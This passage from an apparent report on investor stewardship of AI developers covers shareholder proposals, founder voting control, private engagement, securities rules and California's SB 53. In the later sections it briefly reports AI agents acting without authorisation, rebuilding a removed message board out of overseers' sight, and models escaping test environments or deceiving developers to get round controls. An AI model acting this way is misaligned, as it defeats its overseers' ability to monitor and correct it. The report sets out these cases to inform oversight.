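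The change was milder across the market as a whole. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) found no evidence that companies had become overly aggressive. Filers submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and a slightly higher share of them reached a vote. But social and environmental submissions each fell by about a third, and A&O Shearman thinks filers may have feared exclusion. (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counted about 789 submissions, down from 951.) Filers who objected to an exclusion had to go to court, and six did. When New York pension funds sued AT&T over a workforce diversity proposal, the company quickly agreed to include it. A small religious order might not be able to afford a lawsuit.

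On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8. It argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority, that proposals cost companies much more than they once did, and that few win a majority. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has pointed out that one individual was behind about 41% of the proposals voted on in the latest season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Investors who signed a *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* want the SEC to keep the rule, bring back staff review and add a two-week negotiation period. Low success rates are a weak argument for repeal at companies like Alphabet and Meta, where the founders can defeat any proposal they dislike.

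Without Rule 14a-8, filers would depend on state law and each company's bylaws. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that if neither helped, filers would have to send out their own voting materials, and the company could use the proxies it collects to vote against their proposals unless shareholders ticked a box to prevent it. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the SEC to adopt the repeal, probably followed by lawsuits. A&O Shearman does not expect a final decision in time to affect the 2027 proxy season.

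An investor who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing on 19 November 2026 will not have held them for a year until November 2027, and would be filing a proposal for the 2028 meeting, by which time the rule may be gone. Microsoft has promised one filer that it will keep the existing thresholds for a year whatever the SEC does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The fund could ask Anthropic for a similar but longer promise.

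### Counting without the founders

Published results understate support among ordinary shareholders wherever founders hold shares with extra votes. Analysts correct for this by estimating "independent support", the share of votes in favour after removing the insiders' votes:

Independent support = F / (V − I)

F is the number of votes in favour, V is the total number of votes cast, and I is the number of votes cast by insiders, all of which are assumed to be against the proposal.

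In June 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet to report on the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI. The proposal got 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12.2%. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 7.47 billion votes. Excluding their votes, support was 1.51 billion of about 4.90 billion, or about 31%.

Estimates of outside support depend on who counts as an insider. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) excludes every ten-vote share, including those the founders don't own, and puts support for the Alphabet proposal at about 38%. corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* excludes only Mark Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, which raises support for a nearly identical proposal at Meta from 10.2% to 32.9%. Neither proposal passes under any of these methods, so founder control explains why support looks so low but not why AI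 proposals fail at these two companies.

### What filers have asked for

The table uses those two sources for independent support at Alphabet and Meta, and Glass Lewis for Amazon. The Microsoft result comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The Microsoft vote took place in 2025 and the others in 2026.

| Subject | What filers requested | Votes in favour | Independent support |
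|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Report on the risks of improper use of data | Alphabet 12.2%, Meta 10.2% | 38%, 33% |
| Misinformation | Report on false content made with AI | Alphabet 9.3% | 29% |
| Advertising | Assessment of how Meta uses chatbot conversations to personalise advertising | Meta 6.6% | 21% |
| Data centers | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's demand for energy | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.3%, Meta 6.9% | Alphabet 23%, Meta 22% |
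| Board oversight | AI oversight written into the audit committee's charter | Alphabet 3.7% | 12% |
| Workers | An AI advisory council with a focus on workers | Amazon, almost none | No estimate |
| Military and other misuse | Report on whether checks on customers work | Microsoft, over 26% | No estimate |

No proposal on Alphabet's or Meta's 2026 ballot asked how the company would control far more capable systems, or when it would stop training one. EIN Presswire's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists thirteen topics, and neither question is among them, though the list may be incomplete. On 8 December, Microsoft's shareholders vote on climate, human rights, data in conflict zones and whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

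Part of the reason may be who files the proposals. At Alphabet, the filers were mostly faith-based, union-linked and values-based investors, along with conservative advocacy groups, and many were applying concerns to AI that they already had about other issues. Fund managers are also easier to persuade with harm that has already happened.

The climate proposal could still serve as a model. Alphabet aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but by 2024 they had risen 51%. The filers asked for contingency plans and a stress test of the company's strategy. The pension fund wants a similar plan for what Alphabet will do if safety research falls behind.

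### Support since 2023

*Investor Views on AI Oversight*, from EIN Presswire, is the most detailed study of how asset managers vote. It covers 15 AI resolutions at American companies, 11 from the year to June 2024 and four from the following nine months. Average support, adjusted for insiders' votes, was 30%, compared with 16% for 400 environmental and social proposals in the 2024 proxy year.

That comparison somewhat overstates how popular AI resolutions were. They were more likely than other proposals to reach 30% support (47% did, against 27%), but among proposals that reached that level, average support was almost the same, at 41% for seven AI resolutions and 39% for 107 others. Twelve of the 15 AI resolutions were filed at five technology companies, and the four with the most support, all at 45% or more, concerned misinformation and targeted advertising at Meta and Alphabet. The average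 for AI resolutions therefore reflects investors' views of those two companies more than their views of AI in general.

Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* counted 18 AI proposals in the 2025 season. Eight received more than 20% support from independent shareholders, and five of those received more than 30%. In 2026 the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time, but Glass Lewis found that average support had fallen to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. The Glass Lewis averages include the founders' votes, so they are not comparable with Majority Action's figures.

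Support for some AI proposals changed little in 2026. The training data proposal lost a tenth of a percentage point at Alphabet and gained slightly at Meta, while Amazon's climate proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Much of the latest overall fall in support seems to come from unpopular new proposals, such as one for an advisory council at Amazon and one on Alphabet's water use, which got 1.5%. The larger drop between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain this way.

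Independent shareholders sometimes back proposals about how customers use a company's technology. At Palantir, which sells data software to governments, 56% of non-insider shareholders supported a proposal for a human rights impact assessment, according to the filers.

### Why the largest managers vote against

The 15 European asset managers in the EIN Presswire study supported 77% of the AI resolutions on average, and the 20 American ones supported 30%. BlackRock backed one of the 15 resolutions, and Vanguard and State Street backed none. But Fidelity, MFS and Principal, also American, each supported more than 70%, so nationality doesn't fully explain the difference.

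Managers who voted against these proposals usually wrote that the company's existing policies or disclosures were good enough. Some found a proposal too specific or burdensome, and a few worried about commercially sensitive information. None wrote that AI was immaterial. European managers publish their reasons more often, so these reasons only partly reflect what the biggest American firms think. BlackRock and Vanguard did give similar reasons in 2024 for rejecting most environmental and social proposals, describing many as too prescriptive or unlikely to protect shareholders' returns.

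Filers reply that the existing policies are the problem. Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, says too many companies develop AI at breakneck speed with only their own principles and protocols to prevent harm. Managers who voted in favour were less critical. They often acknowledged that current disclosures were useful but wanted more information on material risks.

The filers of a proposal about halting AI development would have the better argument. Google DeepMind's framework no longer commits it to halt development, so Alphabet could not easily claim to have answered the question already. The fund could avoid being too specific by letting Alphabet choose its own conditions for halting, and information about who may stop a training run is unlikely to be a trade secret.

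A single large asset manager could visibly change the level of independent support for a proposal. BlackRock has about 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, or roughly 7% of the votes cast by shareholders other than the founders. If BlackRock opposed the training data proposal, as it did nearly all the resolutions in the study, switching its vote would have raised independent support from about 31% to 38%.

Written voting policies give little sign that this is coming. Majority Action found in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest American managers or the 25 largest American public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their policies. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) found explicit expectations at 26 of 65 major managers, but it counted position papers as well as voting guidelines.

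The policies that do exist mostly respond to harm after it occurs. San Francisco's pension fund says it will generally not vote on the basis of AI oversight unless there has been a material incident, and may oppose directors if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. Waiting for harm is reasonable with a biased hiring tool, which a company can withdraw and repair, but much less useful with a system that nobody can bring back under control. Railpen goes further and says it will consider supporting resolutions on AI oversight, though it also looks for evidence of "egregious social impact" when deciding whether to oppose directors.

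### What a losing vote can do

Votes on shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta can show what independent investors want, but a proposal can fail even when most of them support it. In 2026, a proposal to give all Alphabet shares equal voting rights won 31% of the vote, or about 96% excluding shares that carry ten votes each. It failed, and the founders kept their extra votes. Meta does not publish results by class of share, so outsiders have to estimate them. A proposal to require Meta to publish those results failed despite winning about 65% of the votes not held by Zuckerberg.

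Founders' votes can keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. A company may exclude a proposal that has had two votes in the past five years if the latest was below 15%, or one that has had three or more if the latest was below 25%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the training data proposal will return in 2027, but Alphabet could exclude it because it has had two votes and got 12.2% in the second. If the founders vote against a proposal and turnout stays the same, it would need about 38% of the other votes to reach 15%, and about 63% to reach 25%.

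The board does at least have to respond in public. Alphabet answered the proposal on board oversight by saying that its full board and existing committees already oversee AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that this proposal influenced the company before the vote, because Alphabet had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, but the evidence for this is thin. The committee met only once in 2025, and it may well have been created before the proposal was submitted, since filers usually submit proposals for a June meeting late in the previous year.

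A fund that wants a shareholder vote to put pressure on a company might do better to start with Amazon, where no founder holds a majority of the votes. Amazon's safety policy had no conditions for halting development when METR surveyed it, so the company would struggle to argue that it had already addressed a proposal asking for them. The fund would first have to get its proposal onto the ballot, and none of the proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2026 got that far.

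## Private and collective dialogue between investors and companies

Most conversations between investors and companies never lead to a shareholder vote. A fund writes to a company and they arrange a call. This route has no minimum shareholding and no 500-word limit, so the pension fund could ask Alphabet several linked questions about stopping and follow up on the answers. But Alphabet can decline to talk, and if it does talk, other investors usually never learn what it told the fund.

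Many asset managers already raise AI in this way. Sodali found 26 with explicit expectations on AI and another 15 that described talking to companies about it.

### A private engagement, step by step

A large pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies and employ only a handful of people to talk to them, so it has to choose which ones to approach. It would normally weigh the size of its holding, the seriousness of the risk and the chance that a conversation will change anything. The company that ranks highest on one of these may rank low on another. The fund probably has a lot of money in Alphabet, but Alphabet's founders can ignore the fund. Microsoft has one vote per share and a record of answering investors, so the fund might learn more there and take what it learns to Alphabet.

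Before writing to the company, the fund should read what the company has published and decide what it wants the company to have changed a year later. "Understand the company's approach to AI safety" is a poor objective, because a meeting could achieve it even if the company changed nothing. "Alphabet publishes the name of the person who can halt a training run" is better, because anyone can check whether it has happened.

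The letter usually goes to the investor relations team. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), a progress report on three years of approaching technology companies, describes how these teams can both help and hinder investors. They may know the company well and bring in the right colleagues, or they may keep investors away from those colleagues. The fund can improve its chances of reaching the right person by saying whom it wants to meet, such as an executive who approves training runs or the director who chairs the risk committee.

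In the meeting, questions about past events work better than questions about policy. A company can prepare an answer to "Do you have a process for raising concerns?" more easily than to "What happened the last time somebody objected to a training run?" Before the call ends, the fund should ask what the company will do next and by what date.

Afterwards the fund sends a written summary and invites corrections, so that both sides agree on what was promised. It also needs to record how far each request has got: whether the company has acknowledged it, committed to it, carried it out, or let a third party confirm that it has done so. If the fund counts all four as success, its annual report to pension savers will make its results look much better than they are.

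If the company does not answer, the fund can escalate. The World Benchmarking Alliance suggests seeking commitments from the board, publicly naming companies that do not respond, and filing shareholder resolutions. The fund can also vote against a director or sell its shares. It helps to set dates for these steps in advance, such as writing to the board after six months of silence. Otherwise, each polite postponement seems too small to justify a harsher step.

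### A letter from New York

Mark Levine, the comptroller who oversees New York City's pension funds, went straight to a late stage of this process in October 2026, when he wrote to Dario Amodei urging Anthropic to pause its stock market listing. The letter became public. cash.ch's *Pensionskassen fordern Verschiebung von Anthropic-Börsengang* reports that he wanted Anthropic to resolve problems of safety, governance and the pace of development first. Anthropic listed on 19 November.

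Levine had little leverage over Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*, the city's funds managed $330 billion, of which about $7 million, or 0.002%, was exposed to Anthropic. Levine also could not credibly threaten to avoid the stock, because the funds track the Russell 3000 index and, the comptroller's office said, would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined it.

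The request was also hard to meet. Levine wanted Anthropic to "fully address" some very large issues, and neither side could easily tell when it had done enough. Anthropic could easily have met a narrower request, such as publishing before the listing who can halt a training run, so investors would have learned something from a refusal. Still, the letter put a large public investor's concerns on record, and trustees elsewhere can now cite it in their own letters.

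### What investors gain and lose by joining together

Few pension funds employ anyone who can judge a test of whether an AI system would resist shutdown. In a group of investors, one member may know the technology, another may know Alphabet's directors, and a third may have a good relationship with Microsoft. The group also owns more shares than any one member. Companies benefit too, because they can answer one set of questions instead of thirty. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that companies facing several separate campaigns were more likely to cite "engagement fatigue" as a reason for not replying.

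The trouble is that members have to agree on what to ask. Suppose a coalition has 64 members, each with a 99% chance of accepting a particular request, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is:

0.99^64 ≈ 0.53

With a 90% chance each, the figure falls to about 0.1%. Real investors influence one another, and a coalition may not need unanimity, but the calculation shows why large groups tend to settle on requests that hardly anyone could oppose.

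Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, describes joint expectations that investors with more than $11 trillion set out in October. The expectations cover published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence of implementation, and assessments of impact. He calls the statement important but notes that it avoids the disputed subjects, such as whether developers should release their most capable models openly. At PRI's annual conference the same month, he heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what they should contain.

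Caldecott wants investors to work out their own beliefs first. He and his colleagues list fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree. Five are about frontier development, including whether progress should slow and whether developers should submit to independent audit. Each question has two possible answers, giving 32,768 combinations, though in practice certain beliefs tend to go together. An investor who mainly fears a catastrophe will want different things from one who mainly fears that a rival country will get ahead. This is a reason for the pension fund to start with a small group that shares its concern about stopping, and to invite others once the question is clearly defined.

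Free riding is a further difficulty. Suppose better safety planning would add $50 million to a company's value, and persuading the company would take $100,000 of staff time. A fund with 0.1% of the shares would gain $50,000, so it would not act alone. Ten such funds could pay $10,000 each and gain $50,000 each, but each would do better still by letting the other nine pay, since it would gain the same amount either way. Universal owners have more to gain from a safer developer, but they too can leave the work to each other. Coalitions try to limit this by making named investors responsible for particular companies and asking members to report what they have done.

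Confidentiality is also harder to maintain in a larger group. A company speaking to twenty investors has to assume that one of them will repeat what it says, so it will probably say less than it would to a single investor.

Membership in investor coalitions has also caused political trouble for large American asset managers. The asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left the climate coalition Climate Action 100+ in February 2024, and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its activities in January 2025 after BlackRock left. An AI coalition that depended on the same firms could lose them just as quickly.

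### Three years of questions to technology companies

The best-documented attempt at joint engagement on AI is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, convened it in 2022. The coalition started with 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, along with 14 civil society groups. Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International lead the investors. PRI gave the coalition its human rights award in 2025. The October statement that Caldecott describes probably came from the same coalition, judging by the total and the four subjects.

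At first the investor coalition asked companies only to publish principles for ethical AI. Within about a year and a half, 19 of the 44 companies it had approached did so for the first time. Since 2024 the coalition has also asked how companies govern AI, how they put their principles into practice, and whether they assess AI's effects on human rights.

World Benchmarking Alliance calls the link between its campaign and the new principles a correlation, and says some companies privately confirmed that investors had prompted or hastened their decision. Those confirmations are useful evidence, but the timing makes the campaign's overall effect hard to measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition launched, and boards then had many other reasons to publish something about AI. Among 100 companies World Benchmarking Alliance has followed since 2020, the number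 with principles rose from 15 in 2021 to 30 by early 2023. A fairer test would compare the companies investors approached with similar companies they did not approach.

Progress has also slowed, even on the easy request to publish principles. In September 2024, 71 of the 200 companies in the organisation's benchmark had done so, or about 36%. By January 2026 the share was 38%, according to Sustainable Investor, although the criteria had changed. Published principles can also be undemanding. The share that mentioned human rights fell from 60% in 2023 to 53% in 2024.

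By November 2025, investors had tried to reach 76 companies. Of these, 52 responded, though a response could be just an acknowledgement, and only 31 agreed to a meeting. Telecom operators and chip manufacturers were fairly willing to talk, but the largest companies, which include most of the publicly listed frontier developers, were not.

Microsoft shared detailed information and let investors speak to its Chief Responsible AI Officer, but Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge the investors' letters, and Meta did not respond. Alibaba and Tencent were generally more responsive than the American platforms. The coalition did not target OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Founder control might explain why Alphabet and Meta engaged so little, but not why Amazon was so much less forthcoming than Microsoft, since no founder holds a majority of the votes at either company. The attitude of senior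 managers probably matters a good deal.

Microsoft has already shown how much a willing company can provide. When some shareholders were concerned that government agencies were using its products to abuse human rights, it hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate independently, and published the scope, method, findings and recommendations. The pension fund could similarly ask Microsoft to let outside reviewers see the confidential version of a plan for stopping and publish their conclusions. Microsoft might find this harder to accept, because the human rights review concerned products already on sale, while a safety plan concerns systems it has not built.

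Two of the coalition's requests come close to addressing long-term safety. Investors ask whether a company's AI committee can veto new and existing products, and they ask for evidence of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. With very little new wording, the fund could also ask whether the committee's veto covers the decision to train a model or only the decision to sell it, and whether red teaming has ever led the company to stop a training run.

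The coalition may not add such questions itself. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance crossroads* explains that the organisation now assesses responsible AI mainly as a social issue, covering matters such as privacy, discrimination and the treatment of workers. Those are serious concerns, and most of the 76 companies do not train frontier models. But as a result, the largest group of investors working on AI has spent three years asking about topics other than long-term safety.

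### The Oxford roundtables and other forums

Other initiatives have brought investors together to exchange views or set standards. The largest was the series of roundtables that informed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's April 2026 report. Investors from Europe, North America and Asia discussed which real-world aims they could pursue on AI, what specific actions they could take, and what would help them.

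The work grew out of a research strand on AI and finance led by Andrew Sutton, a former banker. The strand studies how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail, and how finance might reduce AI's risks by shaping incentives, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). The report starts from the view that people working on AI governance have paid little attention to investors. It is meant to provoke debate and identify new initiatives and resources.

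The roundtables included stewardship staff, some fund managers, and asset owners with a view across all their investments. The report still concentrates on listed shares, though the Initiative considers its conclusions relevant to other assets. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed, many of the participants can approach them as shareholders, while OpenAI remains outside their usual work.

Morrison (2026), in *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI*, summarises conversations between the accounting firm EY and stewardship leaders at institutions managing $55 trillion. According to EY, these investors want to know which board committees oversee AI, who in management briefs the board and how often, and whether directors hear independent outside views. Some thought that listing a director's skill as "technology" was too vague. These questions apply to any large company, but a fund could make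 them more specific to an AI developer by asking who briefs the board about unreleased models.

Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft helped found in 2016, so it has links to developers that most investor groups lack. But the disclosures it recommends in *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* are for companies that use AI in any industry, from hospitals to energy suppliers. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) also covers companies in general. The foundation surveys how they govern AI, and its network includes investors with $5.5 trillion.

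An expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, met in June 2026 and is trying to give investors a common way to judge AI companies. Drawing on that meeting, Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that many investors struggle to tell companies that manage AI risks well from those that only make promises. They note that AI companies received 61% of all venture capital in 2025, so a lot of money is being invested without such a method.

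| Forum | Participants | Main subject | Contact with frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Benchmarking Alliance coalition | 64 investors, 14 civil society groups | Principles, governance and human rights | In depth with Microsoft; very little with Alphabet and Amazon; no reply from Meta |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 62 investors at roundtables | What investors can do, and what would help them | A discussion among investors |
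| EY | Stewardship leaders managing $55 trillion | How boards oversee AI | Advice to boards in general |
| Partnership on AI | A nonprofit with technology companies among its founders | What companies should disclose about using AI | Recommendations for users of AI |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation | Companies surveyed, with results for investors | How companies govern AI | A general survey |
| Global Partnership on AI expert group | Experts on trustworthy AI investment | A common method of assessment | Work on standards |

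Only the World Benchmarking Alliance coalition has a published record of approaching the big developers as shareholders and noting which ones answered. Individual funds' own engagement does not necessarily cover long-term risks. Railpen, for example, has an interest in the whole economy, but its framework for talking to companies about AI concentrates on short- and medium-term risks. PRI thinks investors could also help governments by gathering evidence about which AI risks are financially important, since investors are used to making decisions with imperfect information.

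### What a listed developer may say in private

A developer listed in the United States cannot answer every question a pension fund asks in private. Under Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", a listed company that gives investors material information must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if an executive revealed it by accident. The company may still discuss what it has already published and add small details that help an investor understand it.

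Courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely it is against how much it would matter. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion privately sees a 10% chance that it will have to pause training for a year, and a pause would cut its value by 40%. The expected loss is:

0.10 × 0.40 × $1 trillion = $40 billion

An AI company can discuss how it makes decisions much more easily in a private meeting with an investor than what its next model can do. A fund that alone knew what the model could do might sell its shares before everyone else found out, so the company should not mention this in an ordinary private meeting. It could probably tell the fund which executive has the power to halt a training run, because the name alone would hardly move the share price.

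A listed company may share material information with an investor that expressly agrees to keep it confidential. The investor then generally cannot trade the shares until the information becomes public or is no longer material. An index fund can hardly accept this restriction, since it has to trade whenever the index changes or savers add or withdraw money. A large institution could use an information barrier to keep what its stewardship staff learn from its traders, but many funds prefer not to receive the information at all.

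Listing therefore changes what the fund can hope to get from a conversation.

| Stage | What the developer can say privately | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Private company, such as OpenAI | Almost anything, usually under a confidentiality agreement | It has no duty to answer most outsiders |
| Preparing to list, such as Anthropic from June to November 2026 | Ordinary business information, and discussions of the offer with large institutions | Statements outside the prospectus may look like an improper attempt to sell shares |
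| First 25 days after the offering | Usually little beyond the prospectus | Lawyers advise silence; for Anthropic this lasts until mid-December 2026 |
| Established listed company, such as Alphabet | Public information and minor detail | Anything material must go to everyone, or stay confidential and stop the fund from trading |

While a developer is private, an investor with enough influence can try to see its long-term safety plan. Once the company is publicly traded, persuading it to publish more of the plan is more realistic. The investor gives up some detail, but every other shareholder gets the same information, and outside experts can check it for mistakes.

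Anthropic had legal reasons to be careful when Levine's letter arrived, because it was preparing its offering. Those reasons did not prevent all discussion of safety, since Amodei had published his essay on pacing in September. A company may sometimes cite securities law when it simply does not want to answer. The fund can test this by proposing that the company publish the answer on its website. No single investor would then be told first, so the company would need another reason to refuse.

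The penalties for breaking Regulation FD are modest. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022 to settle an SEC case accusing its executives of giving analysts private information about sales, and investors cannot sue under the regulation itself. But few executives would risk an investigation to answer a small shareholder's questions, so the fund will learn more by sending its questions early and letting the company's lawyers decide what to publish.

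### Acting as a group

American law treats some investors as a single shareholder when they act together. If they jointly own more than 5% of a class of voting shares and agree to buy, hold, vote or sell them together, they must disclose themselves as a group. Twenty funds with 0.3% each would pass that threshold, with 6% between them. In 2023 the SEC explained that investors do not form a group merely by exchanging views, meeting management together or making a joint recommendation that does not bind the board. They might form one by agreeing how to vote if the company refuses. A coalition can therefore share questions and attend the same meeting, while each member decides for itself how to vote.

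The rules for the very largest managers became stricter in February 2025, when SEC staff said that an investor may be trying to influence control of a company if it ties its votes for directors to a specific demand. Such an investor could lose the right to use a shorter disclosure form intended for passive owners. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the change. A pension fund with a tiny stake does not face this risk, but it may find that the managers with the most votes prefer to listen to companies rather than press them.

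Competition law creates a different risk, especially for requests about the pace of AI development. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in rival coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. Investors that jointly told Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic to train fewer models might face a similar accusation. Asking each company to publish its own conditions for stopping is safer, because each still decides for itself. The fund should also avoid sharing one developer's confidential plans with another.

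### Questions on long-term safety

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the pension fund a useful starting point. They want investors to ask developers who inside the company can say no to a decision, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they would benefit if companies took up the idea. That is a reason to examine their proposals carefully, although the questions do not depend on any particular product.

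The list below adapts their questions and adds others about the parts of a plan that developers have left blank.

| Question from the investor | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| When do you expect AI to do most of your own AI research? | A range of dates, how the company will recognise the moment, and when it last changed the forecast |
| What would make you stop training a model, as opposed to delaying its release? | A result that somebody else could measure, set before training begins, and a rule for inconclusive tests |
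| Who can stop a training run tonight, and who can overrule that person? | Names, the date the arrangement began, and whether the company has used it or rehearsed it in front of an outsider |
| How many decisions about training or release changed last year because somebody objected? | A number, what the company counts as a decision, and how it protects the people who object |
| How long did your latest model take to build, and how long did independent reviewers take to check it? | Both periods, with their start and end dates, and what the reviewers had not resolved when the next model began training |
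| In your last serious incident, how long passed between the first sign and somebody understanding it? | Dates, the cause, what the company changed, and whether the change worked when tested |
| For how many months could you stop training and still pay for your computing contracts? | A number, and the assumptions about revenue behind it |
| What would have to happen before training restarted? | The evidence required, who approves it, and whether staff may use the suspended model in the meantime |
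| Who outside the company has checked these answers? | The reviewer's name, what they saw, who paid them, and whether they can publish a disagreement |

A listed developer could answer most of these questions without revealing what its models can do. The questions about forecasts and about how long it could afford to stop are the most likely to involve material information, so the fund should ask the developer to answer them publicly.

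The question about building and checking comes from a proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues that every developer publish how long each takes for every new generation of models. They warn that the ratio doesn't measure safety, because a short review can be better than a long one. They are concerned about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the important doubts about the last one. Suppose a review takes 45 days, and the company begins training the next model 10 days after the review starts. For 35 days, the company is building on a model that reviewers have not finished checking. The fund could then ask which of the reviewers' findings would have been serious enough to interrupt the new run.

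A recent case at OpenAI illustrates the incident question. Engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, even though it had full access to its own systems. OpenAI removed the message board that the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. An investor who asked only whether the company had "taken action" would have been told yes after the first attempt. Asking whether the fix had worked would have been much more informative.

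Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every developer to express support for questions like these and most to publish something, much of which will be fluent but impossible to check. They also fear that market participants will take the exercise as a sign that the problem is under control. Investors can make this less likely by publishing the questions, the date they sent them and which companies answered, without any confidential details. A developer that has left three questions unanswered for two years will find it harder to describe itself as open with shareholders. The fund should meet the same standard of openness and give a reason whenever it marks an answer as inadequate.

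An hour is too short for nine questions. If the fund has time for only one, it should probably ask what would have to happen before training restarted. A company cannot answer that properly unless it has already decided what would make it stop, who would be in charge, and what it would do in the meantime.

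## What regulators can require developers to show

A developer can ignore the pension fund's letter, but the law can require it to disclose information. Whether this helps the fund depends on who sees that information. A law can require the developer to publish it for anyone to read or to send it to an authority in confidence. It can also let the authority inspect documents and models directly, so that the authority doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of them.

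American state laws rely mostly on publication and confidential reports, while the European Union can also inspect.

| Regime | What developers must publish | What they must send in confidence | What an outsider may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of the risks from internal use; serious incidents | The Act creates no inspection power |
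| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a registration statement | No routine audit; the regulator can write further rules |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same | A private auditor sees unredacted material |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Under the code, the framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and examine the model itself |

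### California

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), they must publish a framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards and their use of outside assessors. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require them to give notice before weakening a commitment, as the pension fund would prefer.

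With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. A system card can serve as this report. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Property damage does not include a fall in the developer's share price. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without supervision, or a model evading control.

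California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries that the fund cannot see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that had made none in that period would have nothing to send. Someone could still compare its silence with its framework, which must describe how it assesses this risk.

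Legislators had considered a stronger law. An analysis for the California Legislature records that late amendments removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version described by a California State Assembly committee also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model, or the loss of control of one, qualifies only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft of a model worth billions. The Act's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly, to include thefts that only damage property.

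The break-ins of 2026 show the same problem. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four, and Meta had joined it and OpenAI in disclosing that models had got beyond a test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A case in which nobody was hurt would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception had clearly raised catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The companies made the cases public anyway, but the fund should not assume that the law would have required them to.

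A large developer that breaks the Act, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, so a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

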